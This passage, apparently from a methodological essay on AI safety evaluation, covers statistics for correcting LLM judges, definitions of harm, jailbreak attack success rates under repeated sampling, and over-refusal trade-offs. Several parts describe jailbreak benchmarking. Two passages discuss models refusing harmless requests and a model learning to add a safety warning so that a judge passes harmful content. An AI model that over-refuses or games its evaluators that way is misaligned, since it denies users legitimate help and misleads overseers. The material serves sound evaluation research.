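| True rate | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |

A two-point error in specificity can cut the estimate by two thirds. At a specificity of 92%, false alarms alone would explain all the flags, and below that the formula gives a negative rate. Sensitivity affects the estimate much less. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 3.5% to 4.0%.

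Evaluators also have to include the uncertainty in specificity in the confidence interval. Suppose the cell has 1,000 runs, and people have labelled 200 honest transcripts and 50 lies to measure the judge's accuracy. A simplified version of Lee and colleagues' calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0% to 7.5%. With 2,000 labelled honest transcripts, it narrows to about 1.2% to 5.8%. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labelling, which here works out to about eight honest transcripts for every lie.

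*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to a real judge, GPT-5.4, which classified pairs of comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper as similar or dissimilar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 96.8%). The researchers then corrected its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%, so they included that uncertainty in their intervals. They also had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for every pair.

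The formula divides by Youden's J, so a poor judge makes the result unstable. Fiedler used Mistral Large to judge answers to biology questions. For Gemma 3's answers, J was only 0.094, and its confidence interval included zero. Dividing by 0.094 multiplies any error in the numerator more than tenfold. J was 0.382 for another model's answers, so the judge's errors also differed between the systems. Fiedler recommends checking J before trusting a corrected estimate, and treating all estimates with caution when J is low.

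Gao suggests a simpler correction: multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision. On Gao's data, this lowers the HarmBench classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%, because the classifier misses almost no harmful outputs. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the same calculation gives about 8%, and Gao acknowledges that the correction can't fix low recall. The correction also fails if the precision comes from data with a different base rate. If only 2% of outputs were harmful, the HarmBench classifier would flag about 18% of them all, and multiplying by the old precision would give 15%.

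### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the observed rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Evaluators take the judge's rate over all runs and subtract its average error in a random sample that people have labelled. Suppose the judge flags 8% of all runs. In a sample of 200, it flags 16 runs, but people find lies in only 7 of the 200, so it overcounts by 9 in 200, or 4.5 percentage points. The corrected rate is 3.5%.

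In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. They also study PPI++, a version that adjusts the human labels with the judge's verdicts. It weights the verdicts to minimise the variance, so a bad judge has little influence.

The table compares ways to use 200 human labels when the judge flags 8% of runs and the true rate is 3.5%. The first four rows use the variance formulas for random samples, assuming the judge has scored a very large number of runs. The last row uses the weighted sample described earlier.

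| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 1.8 |
| PPI | 1.6 |
| Human labels alone | 1.3 |
| PPI++ | 1.1 |
| 100 flagged and 100 cleared transcripts, weighted | 0.7 |

The first two methods are worse than ignoring the judge and reporting the rate in the human sample. The judge raises more false alarms than there are lies, and correcting for them adds more noise than its verdicts remove. Lee and colleagues found something similar with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected rate to have a lower variance than the rate from human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also compares using human labels to check outputs directly with using them to calibrate a judge.

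The weighted sample does best here because it uses the judge to decide which transcripts people read. Its standard error is somewhat too small in practice, because about two thirds of such samples would include none of the lies the judge missed. Evaluators would then slightly underestimate both the rate and its uncertainty.

Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, PPI requires the labelled sample to have the same base rate as the runs under test. Suppose the evaluators reuse labels from an older sweep in which 20% of runs contained lies. The judge would have flagged 22% of those runs, an overcount of two points, so PPI would correct the observed 8% to 6% instead of 3.5%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this bias in simulations. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 3.5%, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity hadn't changed.

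Evaluators who can label a fresh sample from the current sweep should therefore use PPI++ or a weighted sample. The Rogan–Gladen formula is more suitable when they have to reuse old labels, but they should label at least a few new transcripts to check that the judge's error rates have not changed.

### Related judges and panels

A judge may favour models from its own family, perhaps because their style resembles its own. Evaluators can check for this by having judges from two families score the same runs. Suppose judge A flags 4% of model A's runs and 7% of model B's, while judge B flags 6% and 5%. Model B is then three points worse under judge A and one point better under judge B. A difference in overall strictness would not reverse the ranking, so at least one judge probably treats the two models differently. Only human labels on runs from both models can show which one. Averaging the two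 judges' rates gives the right comparison only if their biases cancel out.

Many evaluators use a panel of judges and take the majority verdict. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each flag 5% of honest runs, independently of one another, a majority will flag only 0.7% of them. But judges often misjudge the same transcripts. If all three wrongly flag the same 4% of honest runs, and each flags another 1% independently, the majority will still flag about 4%, so tripling the cost of scoring removes only about a fifth of the false alarms.

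Judges from different companies can still make correlated errors. The judges in EvalDetectBench, for example, shared a bias towards conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5, and a vote among them would not have removed it. Evaluators should validate a panel as if it were a single judge, by comparing its majority verdicts with human labels to estimate the panel's own sensitivity and specificity, and then use those estimates in the correction.

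Disagreement within a panel also helps in choosing which transcripts people should read. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) sorts administrative texts into six groups by the votes of three AI readers, then samples texts from these groups, with known probabilities, for people to read. The sample includes texts on which all three AI readers agreed, which is essential because disagreement can't reveal mistakes that all three share.

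## Deciding what counts as harm

All of these corrections for a judge's errors treat the human labels as the truth. If the labellers worked from a bad definition of harm, the corrected rate will precisely measure the wrong thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates measurement error, where the scores don't match the definition, from a conceptual gap, where the definition doesn't match what people care about. It gives the example of a rule that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Software could apply this rule perfectly, but the results would have nothing to do with safety.

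### From a concept to a score

Social scientists have long had to measure contested ideas such as ideology and media bias. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a measurement framework from the social sciences to AI systems and apply it to text that demeans social groups. The framework has four levels.

| Level | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Text that demeans social groups | People mean different things by it |
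| Precise definition | A list of groups and of patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease | The list leaves out slurs, or calling disabled people "inspirational" |
| Rubric | Instructions for counting each pattern | Labellers read the instructions differently |
| Score | The sum of the counts | A bug drops one pattern from the sum |

Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often write a rubric without first defining the concept in detail. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers only a general definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counted, so the scores may mix several definitions. Writing the definition down first also lets more people object to it. A disabled person can easily spot a gap in a list of patterns, but would struggle to find the same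 gap in a classifier.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is named after, and it needs several kinds of evidence. Face validity is whether the definition and rubric look reasonable to a reader. A colleague who notices that the list contains no slurs has found a problem with face validity. Content validity is whether the definition and rubric cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else. A rubric for conversations about self-harm that only checks for dangerous instructions has poor content validity, because a response can also fail by ignoring the person's distress.

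Both of these checks rely on opinion, so evaluators also need data. A score has discriminant validity if it differs from measures of other things. If a score for demeaning text rises and falls with the number of swear words, it probably measures rudeness. A score has predictive validity if it predicts something outside the test, such as how often people come to harm. Evaluators seldom have data on such harm because it usually happens after the conversation ends.

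### One answer under four measures

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix with bleach. The assistant says not to mix bleach with other cleaning products because some mixtures release toxic gas, and that anyone who feels unwell should get fresh air and call a poison line. The bottle carries much the same warning. Evaluators could score this answer in at least four ways.

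| Measure | Question for the scorer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Did the assistant decline? | No, so it fails |
| Compliance | Did it provide what the user asked for? | Yes, so it fails if the question is on a list of harmful requests and passes if it is on a list of harmless ones |
| Severity rubric | How bad is the harm, from 1 to 5? | 1 for the likely result, 5 for the worst possible one |
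| Added help | What can the user do now that a search engine would not have made possible? | Nothing, so it passes |

The compliance verdict depends on how the questions were sorted before the assistant responded, and the severity verdict depends on which outcome the judge considers under the rubric. Most people who ask about bleach want to clean a bathroom safely, but the gas from mixing it with some other cleaners could kill someone. A usable rubric has to specify whether the judge should rate the likely result or the worst one, and whether to rate the topic or what the response adds.

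StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark of forbidden requests, was an early alternative to counting refusals. A refusal scored zero. Otherwise, a judge rated how specific and how convincing the answer was, and the score was the average of the two ratings. This improved on counting refusals because some attacks get a model to answer but make the answer useless. But the score measures the quality of the answer more than the severity of the harm, so detailed instructions for a prank could score as high as those for a serious crime.

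Added help, often called uplift, is the user's chance of success with the assistant minus their chance with ordinary sources alone. It suits harms that are hard to carry out, such as making a weapon, because it excludes information that anyone can find. It works badly for other harms. For example, if a user had said earlier that she wanted to hurt herself, an answer about bleach would still give her nothing beyond what a web search would, but ignoring what she had said would be a serious failure.

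Rosebud, a company that sells an AI journal, describes a test of this kind in *Introducing CARE*. A user says that she has just lost her job and then asks about tall bridges. Rosebud ran the scenario ten times on each of 41 models. In 86% of the runs, the model simply listed bridges, and only three models responded to the possible crisis in all ten runs. A list of bridges is harmless on its own, so a judge that saw only the response would have passed it. The 86% figure comes from one scenario with one wording, so it is poor evidence of how often models miss such signs in general.

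### Refusing too little and too much

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, safety in most studies of attacks on AI models means refusing harmful requests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) argues for a broader definition, under which a safety evaluation should measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. The paper covers requests for harmful content as well as innocent requests with a high risk of accidental harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug.

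*Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, quotes the paper as saying, "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." Yet a model that refused every question about suicide would do very well on a test that counts refusals. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold the operational details that would make an attack easier. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes a model that won't provide instructions for a cyberattack but will explain how an organisation can defend against one.

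Over-refusal means declining or hedging on a request that the model should answer. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers applying for grants to test for both over-refusal and harmful compliance, and lists measuring only one of them as a common fault. Its tests of single messages about suicide and self-harm separate requests with a clear risk, benign requests and ambiguous ones. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6%, 98.7% and 99.3% of the clear-risk requests. Scores this close to 100% barely distinguish the models, so most of the useful information has to come from ambiguous requests and harder tests.

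Combining the two error rates into one score involves a hidden value judgement about how much each kind of error matters. Suppose model P answers 1% of harmful requests and refuses 10% of harmless ones, while model Q answers 5% of harmful requests and refuses 1% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, Q errs on 3% of requests and P on 5.5%. If real users send a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, P would answer 10 harmful requests and refuse 99,900 harmless ones, while Q would answer 50 harmful requests and refuse 9,990 harmless ones.

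| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless requests refused | 99,900 | 9,990 |

Choosing P over Q stops 40 harmful answers but causes 89,910 unnecessary refusals, or about 2,250 for each harmful answer stopped. That would be absurd if the harmful answers were insults, but probably worthwhile if each one gave real help to somebody planning a massacre. Evaluators should publish the rates of harmful answers and unnecessary refusals for each type of harm, so that readers can apply their own weights.

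### What one number hides

Some web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that exposes a user's card details, so the score reflects almost none of the differences that matter to the user.

| Dimension | Agent that abstains | Agent that exposes card details |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A delay | Possible theft |
| Likelihood | Near certain, but trivial | Depends on who sees the details |
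| Specificity | Reveals nothing | Reveals a usable card number |
| Who is asking | An ordinary customer | An ordinary customer |
| Reversibility | The user can try again | The bank can replace the card, but nobody can take the details back |
| Who bears the harm | The user | The user, and perhaps the bank or the shop |

Counting only bad outcomes has a similar problem. If one model insults ten users in 1,000 runs and another leaks one card number in the same number of runs, the first model scores ten times worse. In principle, the right measure is expected harm, which is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. But this requires a common scale for insults and stolen money, and people disagree about that scale more than about the counts.

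The text of a request often doesn't show who is asking. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes a scientist who used Claude in May 2026 while preparing a grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus. Such research can help with vaccines or make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic grew more concerned when it found signs that the work was for a military research body. It said it could not always tell weapons work from medical research, and it blocked such activity out of caution. The same paragraph of the application would deserve help in one case and refusal in another, so a rubric applied only to the response can't give the right verdict in both.

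A single score also hides which part of a response went wrong. Sentio's *Original Research* reports a study that scored six chatbots, including the now outdated Grok 3, on five safety behaviours in simulated crises. It scored encouraging someone to seek help separately from giving them a specific resource, such as a phone number. DeepSeek scored highest on specific resources, with 0.83, and Grok 3 provided none. No model met the standard on all five behaviours. Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing evaluations similarly recommends a pass or fail for each dimension, with results broken out by severity. Evaluators who record each dimension can still compute an average later without losing the separate results.

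### Harm that no single response contains

A user can spread a harmful request over many messages. In Anthropic's example, reported by Kumari, someone asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question sounds kind, but the conversation as a whole reveals a romance scam aimed at vulnerable people. A judge that reads one response at a time would probably pass every response, so it needs to read the whole conversation.

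Anthropic has another model play the user and counts the conversation as a failure if the model under test responds inappropriately at any point. This rule makes sense for harmful instructions, since a later refusal doesn't take them back, but it makes the failure rate depend on the length of the conversation. If a model has a 2% chance of failing at each turn, independently of the other turns, it will fail about 10% of conversations with five turns and 33% of those with 20. A model that ends conversations early will look safer. Evaluators should use the same number of turns in every conversation or report the turn at which each failure happened.

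Single-message tests can also rank models incorrectly. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) found that adding multi-turn tests changed the ranking of leading closed models.

Some harms don't appear even in a full conversation. A user can divide a task among several accounts so that no single conversation contains enough to cause concern. An assistant can also do harm through a slight tendency repeated across many users. For example, an assistant that screens job applications might recommend 50% of candidates from one group and 47% of equally qualified candidates from another. A reader could defend each rejection. The bias appears only when the groups are compared, and evaluators would need about 4,400 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

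For such harms, evaluators have to score a set of outputs as a whole instead of adding up individual scores. They can, for example, write pairs of scenarios that differ only in the candidate's group and compare the recommendations. Pairing reduces the number of runs needed, as it does in comparisons between models. But evaluators have to suspect the bias first, because a sweep that scores each transcript separately won't reveal it.

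### When people disagree

A rubric also needs people who can apply it. For demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues consider sociolinguists, who are good at spotting linguistic patterns; members of the groups concerned, who know from experience what is demeaning; and crowdworkers, who are cheapest but may need more training. These people will sometimes label the same text differently, so choosing who does the labeling partly determines what counts as demeaning.

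How often labellers agree depends heavily on the sample. Gao's two labellers agreed 94% of the time, but almost all the outputs they labelled were harmful. Suppose labellers agree on 99% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones. They will agree on about 95% of a sample if a tenth of its cases are borderline, but only about 80% if half are. A high agreement figure may mean only that the researchers chose easy cases. Evaluators should report agreement on borderline cases separately, where a model is also most likely to behave unpredictably.

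Evaluators usually average the labels or take the majority vote. Suppose 12 people rate two responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). All 12 give the first response a 2. Nine people give the second response a 1, and three give it a 5. Both responses average 2, even though everyone agrees that the first is mildly harmful and the ratings of the second are split between the two extremes. A majority vote would rate the second response harmless.

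Those three people may have misread the rubric, or they may be the only ones who recognised a coded term from their region. Evaluators can find out which by asking the labellers for their reasons, having them relabel some responses a few weeks later, and checking whether the disagreement follows a group such as language or profession. Averaging is the right remedy for noise from labellers who label the same response differently each time, but it lets the larger group decide when people from one group consistently disagree with everybody else.

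The best choice depends on the type of question. Whether a response breaks a company's written policy usually has an answer, and Chouldechova and colleagues treat an expert ruling as the standard in such cases. Evaluators can send these disputes to an expert and keep one label. No comparable authority can settle whether a joke is demeaning, so it is better to keep every label and publish the share of people who found the response harmful, along with who they were. This takes more work and produces a messier table, but it prevents evaluators from marking a judge wrong for siding with a reasonable minority.

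### From scores to outcomes

The clearest test of a harm score is whether it predicts what people do with a model's help. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says that existing evaluations of biological risk arguably miss physical obstacles to making a weapon, and that studies of people in laboratories are probably needed to settle the matter. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

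Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to both leading AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, so the trial measured how much the models helped beyond what the internet provided. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together represent the laboratory work of producing a virus. They received safety training but no laboratory protocols, and the models ran without their safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

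The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group did, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, the AI group's could plausibly have been from about 1.6% to 17%. The trial is therefore compatible with the models doubling the success rate or greatly reducing it, and doesn't show that they were useless.

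The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. Using a model fitted afterwards to the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This pooled analysis is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because Hong and colleagues decided on it after seeing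 that almost nobody had finished, though the low completion also made it sensible to analyse partial progress.

The models had done well on written tests of biology, in some cases better than experts. Novices may not have known what to ask or which answers were wrong. On one task, the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because a video shows hand movements that are hard to describe. This is fairly good evidence that models that beat experts on a benchmark don't give novices a huge advantage in a laboratory.

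The trial doesn't establish whether models with higher benchmark scores help people more, which is what predictive validity requires. Participants could switch freely between the available models, so its results can't be used to compare a high-scoring model with a low-scoring one. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Its participants were novices, and a trained biologist might get much more from the same answers.

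The models have also improved since then. Participants in the trial used Claude Opus 4. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said its 2025 models, including Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company said that for its current models, "the evidence is no longer certain".

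### What imperfect proxies are good for

A trial like this takes months and a laboratory, and OpenAI released GPT-5 while this one was still running. An automated test costs far less and runs overnight. Evaluators can also repeat it on every new version of a model, so they can detect a change even from scores whose connection to real harm is uncertain. If a model that used to answer 2% of a fixed set of harmful requests now answers 9%, its developer should investigate before release.

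There is some evidence that proxies also rank models correctly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings. The models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the test understated how often they did so. But models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. OpenAI gives no figure for the strength of this relationship, so it is hard to know how small a difference in scores is worth acting on.

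Proxies are most useful for deciding what people should read. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each of its conversations right after responding. It records whether the request was potentially harmful, the type of harm, a priority for human review, and whether it refused. The assessment needs only a short instruction and a few words of output. This method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

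Suppose one in 1,000 conversations is harmful. Out of a million, this method would flag about 780 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones. Only 7% of the flags would be correct, so the flag rate would be a very poor estimate of how common misuse is. But people who read all the flagged conversations would find 78% of the harmful ones while reading about 1% of the total. If they read the same number at random, they would find about 11 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues measured these rates against another classifier, so the 78% doesn't account for types of harm that both systems overlook.

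Proxies become less reliable when developers train models to do well on them. Kumari reports that Anthropic cautions that a judge may pass a response because it contains a safety warning, even if harmful information follows. A model trained to pass such a judge could learn to add the warning and still give the harmful information.

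## Rates of harmful output and when they can be compared

Evaluators usually summarise tests of harmful output as an attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that a judge scores as successful. An attack is any procedure for getting an answer that the system would otherwise refuse. Many studies, however, count requests instead of attempts. If evaluators try each of 100 harmful requests 50 times and get at least one harmful answer to 30 of them, they may report a rate of 30%, even if only 40 of the 5,000 attempts (0.8%) succeeded.

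The rate has three ingredients: a set of requests, a rule for combining several attempts at the same request, and a judge. For n requests with K attempts each,

attack success rate = (1 ÷ n) × the sum over all requests of A(J₁, J₂, …, J_K),

where each J is 1 if the judge scores that attempt as a success and 0 if it doesn't. A is the combining rule, which turns the K verdicts into a single 1 or 0 for the request. Under a common rule, A is 1 if any of the verdicts is 1.

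Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of harmful output rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They treat each rate as an estimate of a probability, which depends on the population of requests, the definition of success and conditions such as the number of attempts. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate estimates its own probability accurately (measurement validity). Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, regardless of the number of patients.

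Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, for instance if a developer has trained its new model on the test requests. Sometimes a fair comparison requires different procedures. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and French, but it should define toxic speech the same way in both.

### Requests that are not harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods. The requests covered 16 categories based on AI companies' usage policies. Even without an attack method, the reported success rates ranged from 31% to 52% across models, and they reached 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content. That category includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these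 would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

They also checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy from around the time of the study. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests start with "Can you", so a response may say only that the model can help. Llama 3's response to a request for policy proposals for a candidate contained a request for more information but no proposals. The original study had presented a success rate of over 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's ban on political activities.

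Harmless requests in a test set can make the better model look worse if every answer is counted as harmful. If 40% of the requests are harmless, a model that answers only those has a harmful output rate of 40%, while one that refuses everything has a rate of 0%.

Rates are also hard to compare between categories, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. If a model answers 30% of the requests about crime and 10% of those about hate speech, the crime requests may have been milder. The comparison is reasonable if both sets are samples of what users really ask, but the rates then measure how often each kind of harm occurs in ordinary use, not whether the model is inherently weaker on crime.

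### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 attempts, even though the system's safety hasn't changed.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study's method had 392 responses to each request, while the rival had one. With 392 responses, even a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once 98% of the time, so the two figures are weak evidence of which method is better.

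They then reran part of the study. With one response per request, the success rate on a Llama 2 model stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. With 49 responses per request, it rose with temperature. Higher temperatures reduced the chance of success for many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others, which made at least one success in 49 attempts more likely for those requests.

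Repeating a request unchanged many times can succeed about as often as using an attack method. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests unchanged to another Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got a success rate of 83%. The best of the 17 attack methods had reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges differed, and the 83% includes answers to the harmless requests described above. Still, researchers who propose a new method should show that it works better than repeating the requests unchanged the same number of times.

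The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attack methods on three models. On one model, a method with up to 25 responses per request led a method with one response by 32 percentage points. With a limit of five responses for both, the first method trailed by 50 points. The limit also restricted how the first method searched for a successful wording, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

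The 63% figure for 100 attempts assumes that every request has the same 1% chance. If one request in ten has a 10% chance per attempt and the rest have none, the average for a single attempt is still 1%, but the rate cannot exceed 10%, however many attempts are made. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do, the rate stays at 1%. Converting a rate for single attempts into a rate for 100 attempts therefore requires knowing how the chances vary between requests.

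Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this variation from a small number of attempts. They fit a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the requests' chances of success. Under this model, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many requests have a chance of success close to zero. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that one method had a lower success rate than another at one attempt but a higher rate at 15. The fitted curve applies only to one combination of requests, attack method, system and judge, and its predictions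 reflect the judge's mistakes as well as real successes.

The right rule for combining results from repeated attempts depends on the question. Counting any success suits an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one harmful answer. The single-attempt rate is closer to what someone who asks once would experience. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how reliable an attack is with a stricter rule that requires every attempt to succeed. If each of five independent attempts has a 50% chance of success, the rate is 97% when any success counts and 3% when all five must succeed.

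A similar choice arises when an attack method has several variants. Suppose one variant works on half of the requests and another works on the other half. The success rate is 50% for the best single variant but 100% if a request counts whenever either variant works. If researchers pick the best variant using the same requests they report results on, the reported rate will overstate how often that variant works on new requests.

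Repeated attempts multiply the judge's false alarms too. Suppose a system never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. Over 100 attempts, about 63% of requests will get at least one flag, the same rate as for a system that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. To keep the false rate below 5%, the judge would have to wrongly flag at most about one harmless answer in 2,000. Few evaluators have enough labels to show that a judge is this accurate. Having people read the flagged answers is much easier, since 100 requests with 100 attempts each would produce only about 100 false flags.

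The choice of judge can greatly change the measured rate of harmful output. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2. With one response per request, none succeeded under either keyword matching, which looks for refusal phrases, or a model judge. With 100 responses per request, the rate was 100% under keyword matching and 50% under the model judge. Some responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. The model judge's result is a reason to worry that a system that refuses a request once may comply on another attempt, but without human labels it isn't clear how much of the 50% reflects harmful output.

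### Judges that make more mistakes on one system

Suppose two systems both produce harmful output in 5% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of it for both. The judge correctly clears 98% of the first system's harmless outputs but only 92% of the second's, perhaps because the second system repeats dangerous words when it refuses. The observed rates are then

first system: 0.90 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.4%

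second system: 0.90 × 5% + 0.08 × 95% = 12.1%.

The second system looks almost twice as dangerous. Correcting both rates with the judge's average specificity of 95% gives 1.6% and 8.4%, which makes the comparison worse. The correction works only if evaluators use a separate sensitivity and specificity for each system.

A judge with the same overall accuracy on two systems can still report different rates of harmful output when the true rates are equal. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the judge would be expected to report rates of 46% and 60%. This is because it misses more harm from the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

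In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on real outputs. They ran one attack method on two Llama models with 520 requests, and one of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses. Eight automatic scorers then marked the same responses. Six put the two models within one point of each other, as the human labels did, but two disagreed about which model was weaker.

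| Scorer | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The published counts imply that the moderation tool's specificity was about 98% on Llama 2 and 93% on Llama 3, close to the invented example above. Nearly all of its false alarms on Llama 3 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 harmful responses from Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 from Llama 3, mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. After adjustment for multiple tests, only the moderation tool's difference between the two models was statistically significant. All these error rates depend on one person's labels.

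The rate of harmful output also depends on the cutoff. Wan and colleagues used a judge that scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

Judges can also make more mistakes on one attack method than on another. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight methods, one of which had the highest success rate under keyword matching (96.0%) and the lowest under a model judge (2.7%). They reviewed 50 of the final responses that this method drew from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request in English, which keyword matching counts as a success.

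### How many flagged outputs are harmful

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a larger check of judges on the outputs that attacks produce. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and screened the outputs with an automatic judge. People then labelled 6,642 outputs that this judge had flagged, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. Only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs the wrong way round.)

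The researchers next tested four other judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench judge's accuracy on answers to unmodified requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another. Changing the cutoff would not have helped much. For outputs from one Llama model, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack method, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

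The first judge had already removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the sample consisted largely of difficult cases, and these results don't show that judges are near chance on all outputs. A HarmBench classifier did far better in Gao's comparison, with a precision of 83.5%. Nobody labelled the unflagged outputs, so the study can't show how much harm the first judge missed. But if one flag is enough to count a request as a success, the flagged outputs determine the rate, and the low share of real harm among them is a serious problem.

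The judge made more mistakes on some attack methods than on others. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision for that method. It generated up to 10,000 responses per request, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake. The corrected order is also uncertain, because precision applies to individual flags. A request with several flags is more likely to have at least one correct flag, so the correction may lower the rates too much for methods that produce many flags.

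The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are real and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one flag is real rises from 22% with one flag to about 70% with five and 90% with ten. The gain is probably smaller, because a judge that misreads one answer to a request is likely to misread similar answers. The number of attempts should stay fixed, since any system will eventually collect ten flags if the evaluators keep going. Several flags are most useful as candidates for a person to read.

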